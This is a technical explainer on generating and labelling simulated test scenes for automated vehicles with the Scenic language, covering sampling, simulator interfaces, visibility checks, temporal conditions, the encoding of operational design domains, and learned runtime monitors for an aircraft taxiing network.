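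Pruning must be *sound*, meaning that it removes only positions that would break a requirement. Sound pruning leaves the distribution unchanged because rejection would have discarded the same positions. The 2022 paper describes four methods, which rely on two operations on regions. *Eroding* a region by a distance *d* removes every point less than *d* from its edge, and *dilating* it by *d* adds every point within *d* of the region.

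**Containment.** The compiler can prune positions where an object would not fit inside its required region. Suppose a car's centre is uniformly random on a road 7 metres wide, and the whole car must fit on the road. If the car is 2 metres wide and longer than that, it covers every point within 1 metre of its centre, so a centre less than 1 metre from the road's edge would leave part of the car outside, whichever way it faced. The compiler can therefore remove 1 metre from each side of the road, which leaves 5/7 of the area. With four such cars, only (5/7)<sup>4</sup>, about 26%, of unpruned attempts would put all the centres in the remaining strip, so pruning cuts the number of attempts almost fourfold. Cars at an angle may still stick out, and the sampler rejects those as usual. If the car model is random, the compiler has to use a distance that is safe for every possible model.

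**Orientation.** Some programs restrict both the distance between two cars and the angle between their directions, for example by requiring the cars to be within 40 metres of each other and face opposite ways. The map consists of polygons, each with one traffic direction. For each polygon, the compiler finds all the polygons with a suitable direction, expands them by 40 metres and keeps only the part of the original polygon that lies inside the expanded area. This removes any stretch of a one-way street more than 40 metres from oncoming traffic. No valid scene is lost, because a car there could not have a suitable partner within 40 metres. If each car may deviate slightly from the traffic direction, the comparison of directions allows for both deviations.

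**Size.** In the bumper-to-bumper program, cars stand in lanes 3.5 metres to the left and right of the ego's, so the group is roughly 7 metres wide between the centres of the outer cars. The compiler can infer this minimum width from the `offset by` phrases. A polygon narrower than the minimum cannot hold the whole group, so if one car is in it, another must be in a different polygon, within the maximum distance the program allows. The compiler therefore keeps only the parts of a narrow polygon that are within that distance of another polygon. It leaves wider polygons unchanged.

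The fourth method, **reachability**, was added with support for moving scenes. A car that travels at no more than 12 metres per second and must enter a junction within 10 seconds has to start within 120 metres of it in a straight line. The compiler therefore expands the junction by 120 metres in every direction and removes all starting positions outside that area. If the car must also stay on the road, the compiler can measure the distance along the road instead, which rules out more positions. Without this step, an unsuitable starting position would waste a whole simulation rather than a single draw.

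In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, every scenario they described as reasonable needed at most several hundred attempts per scene, and pruning could reduce that number by a factor of 3 or more. These figures come from flat scenes, mostly of a few cars. The released tool does less pruning than the 2022 paper describes. Scenic's documentation lists only two methods as currently applied, containment and relative heading (the orientation method).

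### Requirements that are nearly impossible

If no scene can meet the requirements, rejection sampling never finishes. Scenic's `generate` function therefore stops with an error after 2,000 attempts by default. The function that generates a batch of scenes has no limit unless the engineer sets one. With the 2,000-attempt limit, about one call in 800 fails if one attempt in 300 succeeds on average. The failure rate rises to 37% if one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, and to 90% if one in 20,000 does.

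These failures can distort the output. Suppose a program has a soft requirement with *p* = 0.5, and its condition holds in only one scene in 10,000. About 82% of the calls that enforce the condition will reach the limit, while the calls that don't enforce it succeed at once. If the engineer's script skips the errors, the condition will hold in about 15% of the finished scenes rather than 50%.

The error message also doesn't show whether the requirements are contradictory or merely hard to satisfy. The impossible program for the badly parked bus produces the same error as one that would have succeeded on attempt 5,000.

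An engineer can often rewrite the program to express more of its constraints as specifiers and fewer as requirements, but this may change the distribution, as `on visible road` did. Scenic's `conditionOn` function fixes some objects as they were in an earlier scene and samples only the others, which helps when one part of the scene is hard to get right. According to the documentation, this function changes the distribution and does not check whether the requirements can still be met.

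Foretellix, a company that sells software for testing automated vehicles, instead generates tests with a constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy all the constraints together. The solver can check for contradictions and report which constraints conflict. In one documented example, it lists two conflicting constraints on where a drive along a road starts and ends, with their line numbers. A solution may still be incompatible with assumptions that the software checks later, in which case the generator tries again, up to 50 times by default.

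### Searching for a scene instead

Babikian, Semeráth and Varró argue in *Concretization of Abstract Traffic Scene Specifications Using Metaheuristic Search* (2023) that Scenic's approach is too limited for systematic safety testing. In their setting, a safety expert describes a scene with any combination of relations between pairs of vehicles. These relations specify whether one vehicle is left of, right of, ahead of or behind another, whether it is close, at medium distance or far away, and whether it sees the other.

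Scenic's specifiers can't express every combination of positional relations. A car placed with `left of` takes its position from one existing object, so the relations in a program form a tree. Babikian and colleagues give an example with three cars and six positional relations, of which Scenic can express at most two. They then show a scene that satisfies the relations Scenic can express but none of the others.

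This objection applies more to specifiers than to the language as a whole. A `require` statement can test any condition on positions and angles. Fremont and colleagues' Mars program, for instance, requires the directions from the rover to the bottleneck and to the goal to be within 10 degrees of each other. An engineer could write the missing relations as `require` statements too, but the sampler would have to satisfy them all by chance.

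Babikian and colleagues also object that Scenic cannot recognise a contradictory description. Their language gives every relation one of four values: true, false, unknown or error. Simple rules fill in what the description implies, for example that two cars close to each other are not far apart. If a relation comes out as both true and false, its value becomes error, and no scene can match the description. This check runs before any search and misses some contradictions, but it never reports one that isn't there.

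A genetic algorithm, which is a kind of general-purpose *metaheuristic search*, can find a scene once each relation has been turned into a score. The score is zero when the relation holds and, in most cases, grows with the size of the violation. For "left of", it is the angle by which the second car lies outside a sector to the left of the first. For a distance relation, it is how far a car would have to move to satisfy the relation. The algorithm starts with a few random placements, then combines and alters them, favouring those with lower scores, until every score is zero. It can improve a scene that meets all the conditions but one, whereas Scenic's rejection sampling discards it.

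Babikian and colleagues compared the two approaches on three maps: a small town from CARLA, part of a Hungarian test track, and a district of Budapest with a tramway. To make sure each description had a solution, they sampled a scene with Scenic and used every relation that held in it as the description. They wrote each description for Scenic in three ways, leaving out as few relations as possible, and counted a run as successful only if the scene also satisfied the relations left out. For each map and number of cars, they ran each method ten times on each of ten descriptions, for up to ten minutes per run.

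For two cars, Scenic was 13 to 141 times faster than the search, depending on how the description was written, but it succeeded less often. With four cars, Scenic's success rate was close to zero, while the search succeeded in 56% to 75% of runs, depending on the map. The search's successful runs took a median of 29 seconds on the Budapest map, 60 seconds on the CARLA map and 233 seconds on the test track. On the test track, even with two hours per run, the search could not handle more than seven cars, and with seven its best version succeeded in 16% of runs.

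Despite these results, Scenic can sample some scenes with more than four cars. Fremont and colleagues' bumper-to-bumper program places thirteen, counting the ego, because its specifiers put each car in a sensible position relative to another. The descriptions in the experiment fixed the relations between every pair of cars, which is far more than most engineers would want to specify. The comparison is good evidence that rejection sampling is the wrong tool for such dense descriptions.

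With this search, engineers cannot control the distribution of scenes. All valid scenes score zero, and the algorithm stops at the first one it reaches. Which scene it reaches depends on the starting placements and how the algorithm alters them, not on probabilities an engineer has written down. This matters little to someone who needs a single example of a rare arrangement. But a detector's precision on a thousand scenes found this way would not estimate its precision under any stated scenario, and a training set built from them would contain an unknown mixture of cases.

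Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which other probabilistic languages use, could in principle search locally and still sample from the intended distribution. They start from a valid scene, propose a small change, such as moving one car, and accept or reject it by a rule that makes the sequence follow that distribution in the long run. Consecutive scenes are similar rather than independent. The chain may also take a very long time to move between two streets if every position between them breaks a requirement. Fremont and colleagues left open whether these methods could work well for Scenic, and the tool's documentation still describes rejection sampling.

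## How a sampled scene becomes labelled images and video

Scenic connects to each simulator through a simulator library and an interface layer. The library can define object classes, regions, the workspace and the actions that moving objects can take, as Scenic's *Interfacing to New Simulators* explains. The interface layer sends each sampled scene to the simulator as commands or files and, if the scene has moving objects, reads back their new positions.

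Scenic checks every requirement against the library's description of the world. If that description is wrong, a scene can meet all the requirements and still look wrong in the image.

### A map traced from a picture

*Grand Theft Auto V* is closed-source and has no format for describing scenes, so Fremont and colleagues wrote a plugin based on an existing one called DeepGTAV. Their plugin calls the game's internal functions to create each car, place the camera, and set the clock and weather.

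The game does not supply a road map either, so the researchers made one from a schematic bird's-eye picture of the game world. They converted the picture to black and white, with the roads in white, and ran edge detection to find the kerbs. To estimate the direction of traffic, they matched each kerb point with the nearest kerb point across the road and assumed that traffic flows at right angles to the line between them. This assumption is reasonable on a straight street but less so at a junction, where the nearest point opposite may belong to another road.

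Some of the resulting scenes had cars on pavements or central reservations. The requirement that cars stay on the road could not catch these, because the mistake was in the `road` region itself. Fremont and colleagues removed the visibly wrong images by hand, so the dataset also depends on what the person filtering found acceptable, a condition that appears nowhere in the program. They note that a purpose-built simulator, such as the robotics simulator Webots, does not need this step.

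### One program for several simulators

CARLA's maps come with road networks in OpenDRIVE, a standard file format, so nobody has to trace them. Scenic also has an abstract driving library that reads such files and defines lanes, junctions, cars and pedestrians without reference to any simulator. The Scenic documentation describes it as a protocol that various simulator interfaces can implement. A program written for it might look like this:

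```
param map = localPath('Town01.xodr')
model scenic.domains.driving.model
ego = new Car
new Pedestrian on visible ego.road.sidewalkRegion
```

To run the program in CARLA, an engineer uses the command line to replace the abstract library with CARLA's own, without editing the file. Fremont and colleagues ran one program unchanged in both CARLA and LGSVL, a driving simulator from the electronics company LG.

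The images will differ between simulators, since each has its own vehicles, buildings and lighting. The positions may also follow slightly different distributions. For example, if one simulator's cars are longer, they will fit in fewer positions.

A single setting can also change the images a great deal. According to CARLA's guide to Scenic, the `carla_map` parameter loads a map's buildings, trees and other assets. Without it, CARLA builds the world from the OpenDRIVE file alone, so an engineer who forgets to set it could train a detector on streets without buildings.

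### Gazebo, where no fixed library would do

An abstract library works for driving because most driving programs need the same few kinds of object. Gazebo, a popular general-purpose robot simulator, has no such common set of objects, since a farm robot needs plants and tractors while a warehouse robot needs shelves and boxes. *GzScenic* (Afzal, Le Goues and Timperley, 2021) presented a tool that generates a Scenic library for each project from a list of the 3D models the engineer wants to use.

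For each model, GzScenic calculates a bounding rectangle and writes a Scenic class with those dimensions. It also infers from the model's shape whether the object's size may vary. A model made of one simple shape, such as a box, may vary from half to double its original size, while a table with separate legs keeps its dimensions. The engineer can override this inference. GzScenic can handle all but 12 of the 283 models that come with Gazebo. After the classes are written, Scenic samples a scene and GzScenic saves it as a Gazebo world file. GzScenic puts waypoints and the robot's starting position in a separate file, because the engineer's test software launches the robot and gives it its task.

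The tool inherited Scenic 2's two-dimensional geometry. A hoop took up as much room as a solid square, so nothing could be placed inside it. To put a cube on a table, the engineer had to set the cube's height by hand and allow collisions for both objects. This was risky because a table allowed to collide with the cube could also overlap a chair.

GzScenic produces only static scenes. In *Scenic for ROS*, Torfah, Kim and colleagues (2024) presented a live connection to Gazebo through the Robot Operating System (ROS), which passes messages between parts of a robot's software. They used it to test a Toyota robot that fetches a bottle of water along a corridor containing chairs, and found that the robot failed to avoid chairs when moving backwards.

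### What the renderer decides

In *Grand Theft Auto V*, a Scenic program sets the time, the weather and each car's position, angle, model and colour. The game determines everything else about the image, including the textures, the reflections on wet asphalt and how headlights scatter in rain. The program cannot dent a car's door, for example, because each model has a fixed 3D shape and the game allows changes only to its overall colour.

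The dividing line depends on which settings the simulator exposes. Fremont and colleagues have even varied the mass of objects. If a simulator has a setting for camera noise, a program can randomize it. If it has none, every image has whatever noise the simulator's makers built in, or none at all. The program's text gives no sign of this, so two engineers who agree on every line may still get training sets of very different quality. (Whether a detector's results carry over to real sensors is a separate question, which needs real data.)

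The simulator also provides the sensors. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists colour cameras, depth cameras, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), radar, and a segmentation camera that marks each pixel with the kind of object it shows. It also lists sensors for satellite positioning, acceleration and collisions. According to CARLA's *Sensors and data*, some sensors return data at every simulation step and others only when an event occurs. A camera that returns an image at every step produces video.

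Scenic's *Supported Simulators* lists CARLA, LGSVL, Webots, *Grand Theft Auto V* and the flight simulator X-Plane. It also lists a small built-in physics simulator, which draws top-down views for debugging but does not produce camera images. The list is probably out of date, since it mentions CARLA versions only up to 0.9.13, while CARLA's guide for its Unreal Engine 5 version also covers Scenic. Torfah and colleagues also showed a scenario in Meta's indoor simulator Habitat, in which one robot carries a box to a person while a second robot walks back and forth.

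Scenic's list includes no neural renderers, which learn the appearance of a place from recorded images and then draw it from new viewpoints. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* (2026) for one such renderer, which represents a street as many small blurred blobs called Gaussians, describe a new command that lets other software request a batch of camera images. An interface layer could call such a command, but someone would still have to write the simulator library to specify where the roads are in the reconstructed street and which objects a program may add or move.

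### Which objects are visible

A bounding box is only a correct label if the camera can see the object inside it. Scenic 2 tested this by checking whether the corners of an object's bounding box lay within the ego's field of view. The test did not account for anything between the camera and the object, so a car behind a building counted as visible. It could also miss a visible object, such as a long lorry crossing close to the camera, which might fill the picture while all its corners lie outside the field of view.

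A detector trained on images with the first kind of error learns to predict cars where the image shows only a wall. In a test set, the same error makes a correct non-detection count as a false negative, which lowers recall. According to Vin and colleagues, earlier users of Scenic had to remove such images by hand.

In Scenic 3, an object's shape is a *mesh*, a surface made of triangles, which Scenic can load from standard 3D file formats. Regions can be meshes too. For example, a mesh of an ocean gives a surface for placing boats and a volume for placing submarines.

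Scenic 3 checks whether an object is visible by tracing rays from the viewer towards it and seeing whether any reach it without hitting something else first. The field of view can be a camera's or the all-round view of a lidar. To save time, Scenic only sends rays in directions where they could hit the object, and the engineer can set how dense the rays are.

At a density of five rays per degree, a car seen from the side, 4.5 metres long and 1.5 metres high, would get about 100 rays at a distance of 75 metres. Neighbouring rays would be 26 centimetres apart there, so a bumper showing 15 centimetres past a wall could fall between them, and Scenic would then label the car hidden. Doubling the density halves the gap but requires four times as many rays.

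Exact operations on meshes are slow, so Scenic first tries faster checks that settle the easy cases. For instance, two objects cannot collide if their bounding boxes do not overlap. Vin and colleagues report that these checks can make sampling 10 to 1,000 times faster than doing the full mesh calculations every time. Scenic 2 never did those calculations, so this result does not mean that Scenic 3 samples faster than Scenic 2.

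Ray tracing also does not fix an incomplete library, because only objects represented in Scenic can block its rays. In CARLA, the trees and buildings come with the simulator's map, while Scenic reads the roads from an OpenDRIVE file, so a tree could hide a pedestrian whom Scenic labels as visible. If the scene contains only one pedestrian, an engineer can check the label by counting the pedestrian pixels in the segmentation camera's image. Otherwise, the Scenic program has to create the obstructing objects itself.

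### Moving objects

Video needs objects that move. In Scenic, an object moves if it has a *behaviour*, a function that runs throughout the simulation and issues actions such as "set the throttle to 0.5". Here is one for a parked car that pulls out as the ego approaches:

```
behavior PullOut():
    while (distance from self to ego) > 20:
        wait
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior()
    interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Pedestrian) < 8:
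        take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(1)
```

Scenic divides time into steps. The car stays still until the ego is within 20 metres by repeating `wait`, which lets one step pass without any action. It then follows its lane, using a behaviour from the driving library. The `interrupt` clause adds an exception without changing that behaviour. At the start of each step, Scenic checks whether a pedestrian is within 8 metres. If so, it suspends the lane-following and applies the brake for one step. Once no pedestrian is within 8 metres, lane-following resumes where it left off.

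A behaviour can have several interrupts, and later ones take precedence over earlier ones. Fremont and colleagues describe a car that follows its lane, overtakes when an obstacle is less than 20 metres ahead, and breaks off either manoeuvre when a collision is less than 5 seconds away. An interrupted behaviour cannot always resume. For example, a car that has swerved onto the verge to avoid an accident no longer has a lane to follow. A programmer can therefore give a behaviour conditions that must hold while it runs. If a condition fails, Scenic discards the simulation unless the program includes a way to recover, such as steering back onto the road.

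The ban on branching on random values doesn't apply inside behaviours, because Scenic draws those values during the simulation rather than beforehand. A simulated driver can make small random changes to its braking at every step, or decide at random whether to stop.

During a simulation, Scenic and the simulator take turns:

1. Scenic checks the conditions that apply to the whole simulation and decides whether to continue, stop or discard it.
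2. Scenic runs every behaviour for one step and collects the actions.
3. The interface layer sends the actions to the simulator, which advances the physics by one step.
4. The interface layer reads back the position, speed and other properties of each object.

The ROS version by Torfah and colleagues uses three functions for this exchange: `setup` creates a communication node for each moving object, `step` publishes the object's actions, and `getProperties` listens for its new state. Scenic's `record` statement can save chosen values at every time step, which provides the labels for each video frame.

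Fremont and colleagues define the program's output as a starting scene and a *policy*, a function that takes the history of the simulation so far and returns the next actions, possibly at random. The simulator's physics determines the trajectories, so full braking might stop a car in 10 metres in one simulator and in 14 in another. The ego's driving also matters if the system under test controls it. With a new version of its detector, the ego may brake earlier, and the parked car will then react to a different approach. Two detectors tested this way therefore receive different video. To give them identical frames, an engineer can record one simulation and run both detectors on the recording. Scenic 3 can also save and replay whole simulations.

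### Combining scenarios

An engineer can define the parked car as a named scenario, `ParkedCar`, with the gap to the kerb as a parameter, and reuse it in larger scenarios. `do ParkedCar(), ParkedCar(0.5)` runs two copies at once. Scenarios can also run one after another or interrupt each other. New cars may then appear in the middle of a simulation, and Fremont and colleagues advise requiring that they start where the ego cannot see them. Otherwise the video would show a car appearing from nowhere.

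Scenic can also choose among scenarios at random:

```
do choose {RedLightRunner: 2, Jaywalker: 1, ParkedCar: 1}
```

When all three scenarios are possible, a driver runs a red light in half of the scenes. Scenic leaves out any scenario whose preconditions do not hold, and `ParkedCar` requires a hard shoulder, so on a road without one that share rises to two thirds. The mix of events in a dataset therefore depends on the map as well as the weights.

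### Conditions on a whole simulation

Some conditions concern the order of events, for example that cars A and B enter a junction only after car C. In Scenic 2, an engineer had to write a *monitor* for this, a function that runs alongside the simulation, remembers which cars have entered and rejects the simulation if the order is wrong. Fremont and colleagues needed eight lines for a condition of this kind. (Monitors still exist, but Scenic 3 no longer enforces them automatically. Unless the program also contains a `require monitor` statement, they have no effect.)

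Scenic 3 accepts such conditions in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of states. *always p* means that *p* holds at every step, *eventually p* means that it holds at some step, and *next p* means that it holds at the following step. *p until q* means that *q* holds at some step and *p* holds at every step before it. The condition on the three cars becomes one statement, "A and B are not in the junction until C is". A car counts as in a region only when all of it is inside, so the front of car A may already be in the junction when C enters.

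Vin and colleagues used LTL to generate a difficult case for a self-driving car's perception system. The ego approaches a junction where it must give way, and another car approaches on the crossing road. The program places several buildings along that road to block the view, with some randomness in their positions and angles, and scatters others behind it to vary the background. One line selects the hard cases:

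```
require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75
```

The crossing car must stay hidden until it is less than 75 metres away. At that distance, if both cars are equally far from the point where their paths cross, each is about 53 metres from it. At 15 metres per second, they will reach it in 3.5 seconds. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop, which leaves the perception system and the planner about 2.3 seconds to detect the other car and react.

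The condition does not require the crossing car ever to come into view, because it constrains nothing once the distance falls below 75 metres. If the cars start closer together than that, the condition holds from the first step, even if the crossing car is in full view. The engineer has to rule out such starting positions separately.

The condition also depends on the new visibility test. Vin and colleagues show a frame in which buildings completely hide the crossing car. Scenic 2 would have labelled that car visible, so the same line of code would have discarded the simulations they wanted.

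Retrying rejected simulations from the same scene can also distort the distribution. Suppose the drivers behave randomly, so that the condition holds in one out of ten simulations from starting scene A and nine out of ten from scene B. If both scenes are equally likely at the start, the accepted simulations should contain nine from B for every one from A. By default, Scenic 2 tried up to 100 simulations from the same scene before giving up, so nearly every A and every B would have produced an accepted simulation, and the two would have appeared about equally often. Scenic 3 defaults to a single attempt, after which the sampler has to draw a new scene. The Scenic release notes give efficiency as the reason for the change, since repeated simulations from one scene may well fail in the same way, but it also brings the proportions closer to what the program specifies.

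The case study produced image sequences in which every frame is labelled by whether the crossing car is visible. Vin and colleagues intended them for training or testing, though they did not report results for a detector. In training, the frames before the car appears are useful examples of a junction that looks empty. In testing, the labels allow an engineer to measure a detector's delay as well as its accuracy. If the car comes into view at frame 120 and the detector first detects it at frame 135, the delay is half a second at 30 frames per second. An ego vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in that time.

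## Writing an operational design domain as a program

Developers usually write an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which their system should work, as a list of attributes, such as road type, rainfall and speed, with permitted values for each. Standards supply a shared vocabulary for these attributes. The British Standards Institution published PAS 1883 in August 2020, and the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 34503 in August 2023. Both group the attributes into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, such as other traffic.

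OpenODD, from the industry association ASAM, is a language for writing machine-readable ODDs. An ASAM committee was still developing it when Shakeri surveyed the field in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024). *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenODD among existing formats and describes it as based on YAML, a plain-text notation for structured data.

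### An ODD is a set

Shakeri gives these lists a precise meaning. Let *A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *A*<sub>n</sub> be the attributes and *D*<sub>1</sub>, …, *D*<sub>n</sub> the sets of values they can take. The *operational domain* contains every combination of values:

OD = *D*<sub>1</sub> × *D*<sub>2</sub> × … × *D*<sub>n</sub>.

A specification consists of simple statements, such as "speed < 60 km/h", joined by "and" and "not". The ODD is the part of the operational domain where the specification is true. Shakeri's example is a vehicle that may drive only on motorways, with no pedestrians present, and below 60 km/h. Ignoring speed, three road types with pedestrians either present or absent give six combinations, and the ODD allows one of them.

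Shakeri objects to the phrase "ODD taxonomy" in the standards, because an ODD belongs to one vehicle, while the standards list attributes of the world that any vehicle might meet. Someone writing a scenario program can therefore use a standard as a checklist of things that could vary, and the ODD to set the limits.

Limits on single attributes are often not enough to define an operational design domain. Christensen and colleagues distinguish the ranges of the parameters from the relations between them. For example, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed. In a scenario program, a range is written as the limits of a distribution, and a relation is written as a requirement or as a dependency between random values.

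### Translating a small ODD

Suppose a developer states this ODD: two-lane urban roads, daylight, rain up to moderate, and speeds up to 50 km/h. A first translation into Scenic, using the driving library and a map of a town, might be:

```
streets = [r for r in network.roads
           if r.forwardLanes and r.backwardLanes
           and len(r.lanes) == 2]
param sunAltitude = Range(0, 60)
param rainRate = Range(0, 0.77)
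ego = new Car on Uniform(*streets)
require always ego.speed <= 13.9
```

The engineer made up the two parameter names, so the interface layer has to convert them into settings that the simulator accepts. Each line also specifies a detail that the ODD did not.

| Attribute | Translation | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane urban roads | region | one lane each way, or two? |
| Daylight | parameter with a distribution | sun above the horizon, or enough light? |
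| Rain up to moderate | parameter with a distribution | how many millimetres an hour? |
| Up to 50 km/h | requirement | whose speed? |

The roads translate most cleanly, because the map records how many lanes each road has. "Urban" depends on the choice of map.

The program has to define daylight and rain numerically. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) puts the boundary between moderate and heavy rain at 0.77 centimetres an hour and the lower limit of sunlight at about 108 lux for a self-parking car. The program above uses the same rain limit but defines daylight by the height of the sun, so it could count a very dark afternoon as daylight even when the light is below 108 lux. Many simulators also set rain as a percentage of some maximum, so someone has to work out which percentage corresponds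 to 0.77 centimetres an hour.

How to encode the speed limit of 13.9 metres per second depends on whether the system under test controls the ego's speed. If a scripted behaviour drives the ego because the engineer only wants images for a detector, the requirement correctly enforces the ODD's limit. If the system itself drives, the requirement makes the sampler discard every run in which the system goes too fast, perhaps because it misread a sign, and the engineer wants to see those failures. In that case, the speed limit belongs in the specification of what the system must do.

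Other conditions translate badly or not at all. Glare depends on the sun's height, the camera's direction and often a wet road. A program can arrange all of these, but the renderer determines whether the image shows glare. It is also rare for the sun to be both low and in front of the camera. If the streets run evenly in all directions, the camera points within 10 degrees of the sun's compass direction in one scene out of 18. The sun is below 10 degrees in one scene out of six, so about one scene in 108 meets both conditions.

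In most simulators, lane markings are part of the road surface, so a program can vary their wear only if the simulator has a wear setting or alternative textures. Unusual objects are harder to cover, because nobody can list everything that might lie on a road. A program that chooses among fifty 3D models of debris covers only those fifty, while the ODD's author probably meant any object.

Omitting an attribute also means different things in an ODD and in a program. The small ODD does not mention fog. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a system may operate at every value of an attribute that its ODD omits, so this vehicle must cope with thick fog. A program that omits fog gets the simulator's default, which may be clear air in every scene. The same applies to pedestrians, since the program above creates none.

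### Choosing the weights

The ODD allows any rain rate from zero to 0.77 centimetres an hour but does not specify how likely each rate is. `Range(0, 0.77)` makes them all equally likely. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance count rain below 0.25 as light, so about 32% of the scenes have light rain and 68% have moderate rain. All the scenes are within the ODD, but almost none are dry, because a continuous distribution gives the exact value zero a probability of zero. In most cities, dry weather is the most common.

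The choice of street is also weighted. `Uniform(*streets)` gives every street the same chance, so a 50-metre street appears as often as a one-kilometre street, and the ego vehicle is 20 times as likely to be placed on any given metre of the shorter one. Drawing the sun's height separately from the rain treats the two as independent.

A program therefore has to meet two conditions before it represents an ODD. It must produce no scene outside the ODD, and it must give every part of the ODD that matters some probability. Infinitely many programs meet both conditions, and they can give very different test results. Suppose a detector finds 95% of cars in dry weather, 90% in light rain and 60% in moderate rain. If 80% of the scenes are dry, 15% have light rain and 5% have moderate rain, its overall recall is 92.5%. With equal shares, it is 81.7%. The detector and the ODD are the same in both cases.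 (A bound on the failure rate also holds only for the weights behind it.)

*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) includes a Scenic program that generates scenes for an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway. It rains in one third of the scenes, and only under the three heaviest of six cloud types. Rain intensity is between 25% and 100% of the simulator's maximum, so drizzle never occurs, and a reader can see this from one line of code.

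Engineers can base the weights for some conditions, such as rain, on real frequencies from weather records and traffic counts. For others, they can fit a distribution to recorded drives, but that distribution will reflect where and when the recording vehicles drove. Some ODDs already include frequencies. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes aviation ODDs by the permitted range of each parameter and, where relevant, by how often its values occur. Where there are no data, an expert has to estimate the weights.

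Engineers also depart from the real frequencies on purpose. If 5% of driving takes place in moderate rain, a test set of 1,000 scenes contains about 50 such scenes, which is few for measuring recall. Equal shares raise the number to about 333. To recover the overall figure for real driving, the engineer multiplies each scene's contribution by its real share divided by its share in the test set. Here the factors are 0.15 for moderate rain, 0.45 for light rain and 2.4 for dry weather, which turn the 81.7% back into 92.5%. This works only if somebody has recorded both sets of shares, and the program is a good place for them:

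```
# Real shares of driving time: dry 80, light 15,
# moderate 5 (city rain gauge, 2016-2025).
# Equal shares here, to get enough rain for testing.
param rainRate = Discrete({
    0: 1,
    Range(0, 0.25): 1,
    Range(0.25, 0.77): 1})
```

A colleague can now dispute the source or the decision, and version control shows who changed a weight and when. The colleague should also count how often each condition occurs in a few thousand sampled scenes, since requirements can make the frequencies differ from those written in the code.

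An engineer who only wants to find failures may prefer not to choose weights. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes an extension to Scenic for this purpose, in which an external sampler sets the values of selected parameters.

### Operating conditions from recorded data

For complex systems, experts may not know how the limits on different parameters depend on one another. Christensen and colleagues derive the ODD from recorded operation instead. They treat each recorded condition as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Around each point they place a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. If *α*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the value of the *i*-th function at a new condition *x*, the total *affinity* of *x* is

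*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)) · (1 − *α*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)) · … · (1 − *α*<sub>N</sub>(*x*)).

For example, two nearby points that contribute 0.6 and 0.5 give an affinity of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold.

The algorithm gives wide functions to points with close neighbours, to fill the gaps between them, and narrow functions to isolated points. If engineers know that certain conditions lie outside the ODD, the algorithm shrinks the nearest functions until those conditions have a low enough affinity. It then uses held-back recordings to set the threshold so that a new condition of the recorded kind has at most a chosen probability, say 10%, of being wrongly excluded.

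Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. The true ODDs were known, so they could check the results. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part, then classified a million test conditions for each. At every threshold, more than 99% of the conditions that the method placed inside the ODD were inside it. But when the threshold was set to wrongly exclude 10% of valid conditions, the method recognised only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The 10% rate applies to conditions like the recorded ones, while many of the test conditions came from parts of the ODD that the recordings did not cover.

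The method did much better than the simplest alternative, drawing the tightest convex shape around all the recorded points. Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the vertical data and checked how often each method still counted conditions from that region as valid. The convex shape accepted 55% of them, and the new method accepted 4%. Marking points from the region as forbidden reduced the new method's rate to about 0.6%.

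These results show that the method can trace the conditions a system has operated in, which are not necessarily the conditions it is safe in. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the ODD includes dangerous conditions that occur in the recordings and leaves out harmless ones that nobody recorded. The ODD is also still a set of conditions without probabilities. The algorithm merges repeated observations of the same condition so that frequent conditions do not distort the boundary, but it keeps a count of the repeats, which an engineer could use as a starting point for a scenario program's weights.

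### Learning the conditions from simulated runs

Simulation can show the conditions under which a system works, as well as those it has already encountered. Boeing's neural network TaxiNet uses a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a controller steers accordingly. Torfah and colleagues started from their taxiing program and learned the conditions under which TaxiNet could be trusted. They wanted a *runtime monitor*, a program that runs alongside the system and warns when it is about to leave those conditions, so that a safer controller can take over.

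The scenario program chose a time between 6 am and 6 pm, the clouds and rain, and a starting position up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. Torfah and colleagues ran 500 simulations and learned the monitor in four steps:

1. They kept only data that a real aircraft could observe reliably. A simulator supplies the exact state of everything, but a monitor cannot rely on that in operation.
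2. They cut the runs into short windows and labelled each one by what happened afterwards. They skipped five time steps, to leave time for a reaction, and called the window safe if the aircraft met the condition in at least eight of the next ten.
3. Some windows can look identical but have different labels. A cautious rule treats all of these as unsafe.
4. An algorithm learned a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the observations. Torfah and colleagues weighted the errors so that it preferred a false alarm to a missed danger.

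The first monitor used the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the aircraft's own shadow confused the network. It raised far fewer under thick cloud, when there was no shadow. The result is a readable description of a limit that TaxiNet's makers had not stated, but it applies to one version of the network. In earlier work, retraining on afternoon images had removed the effect of the shadow, so the retrained network would have a larger ODD.

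In many simulations, however, the aircraft still left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. Torfah and colleagues then gave the monitor information about skid marks over the last ten time steps, and it learned to switch to the safe controller on long stretches of them and switch back afterwards. They illustrate the improvement with example runs but do not report how often the aircraft left the runway with and without each monitor.

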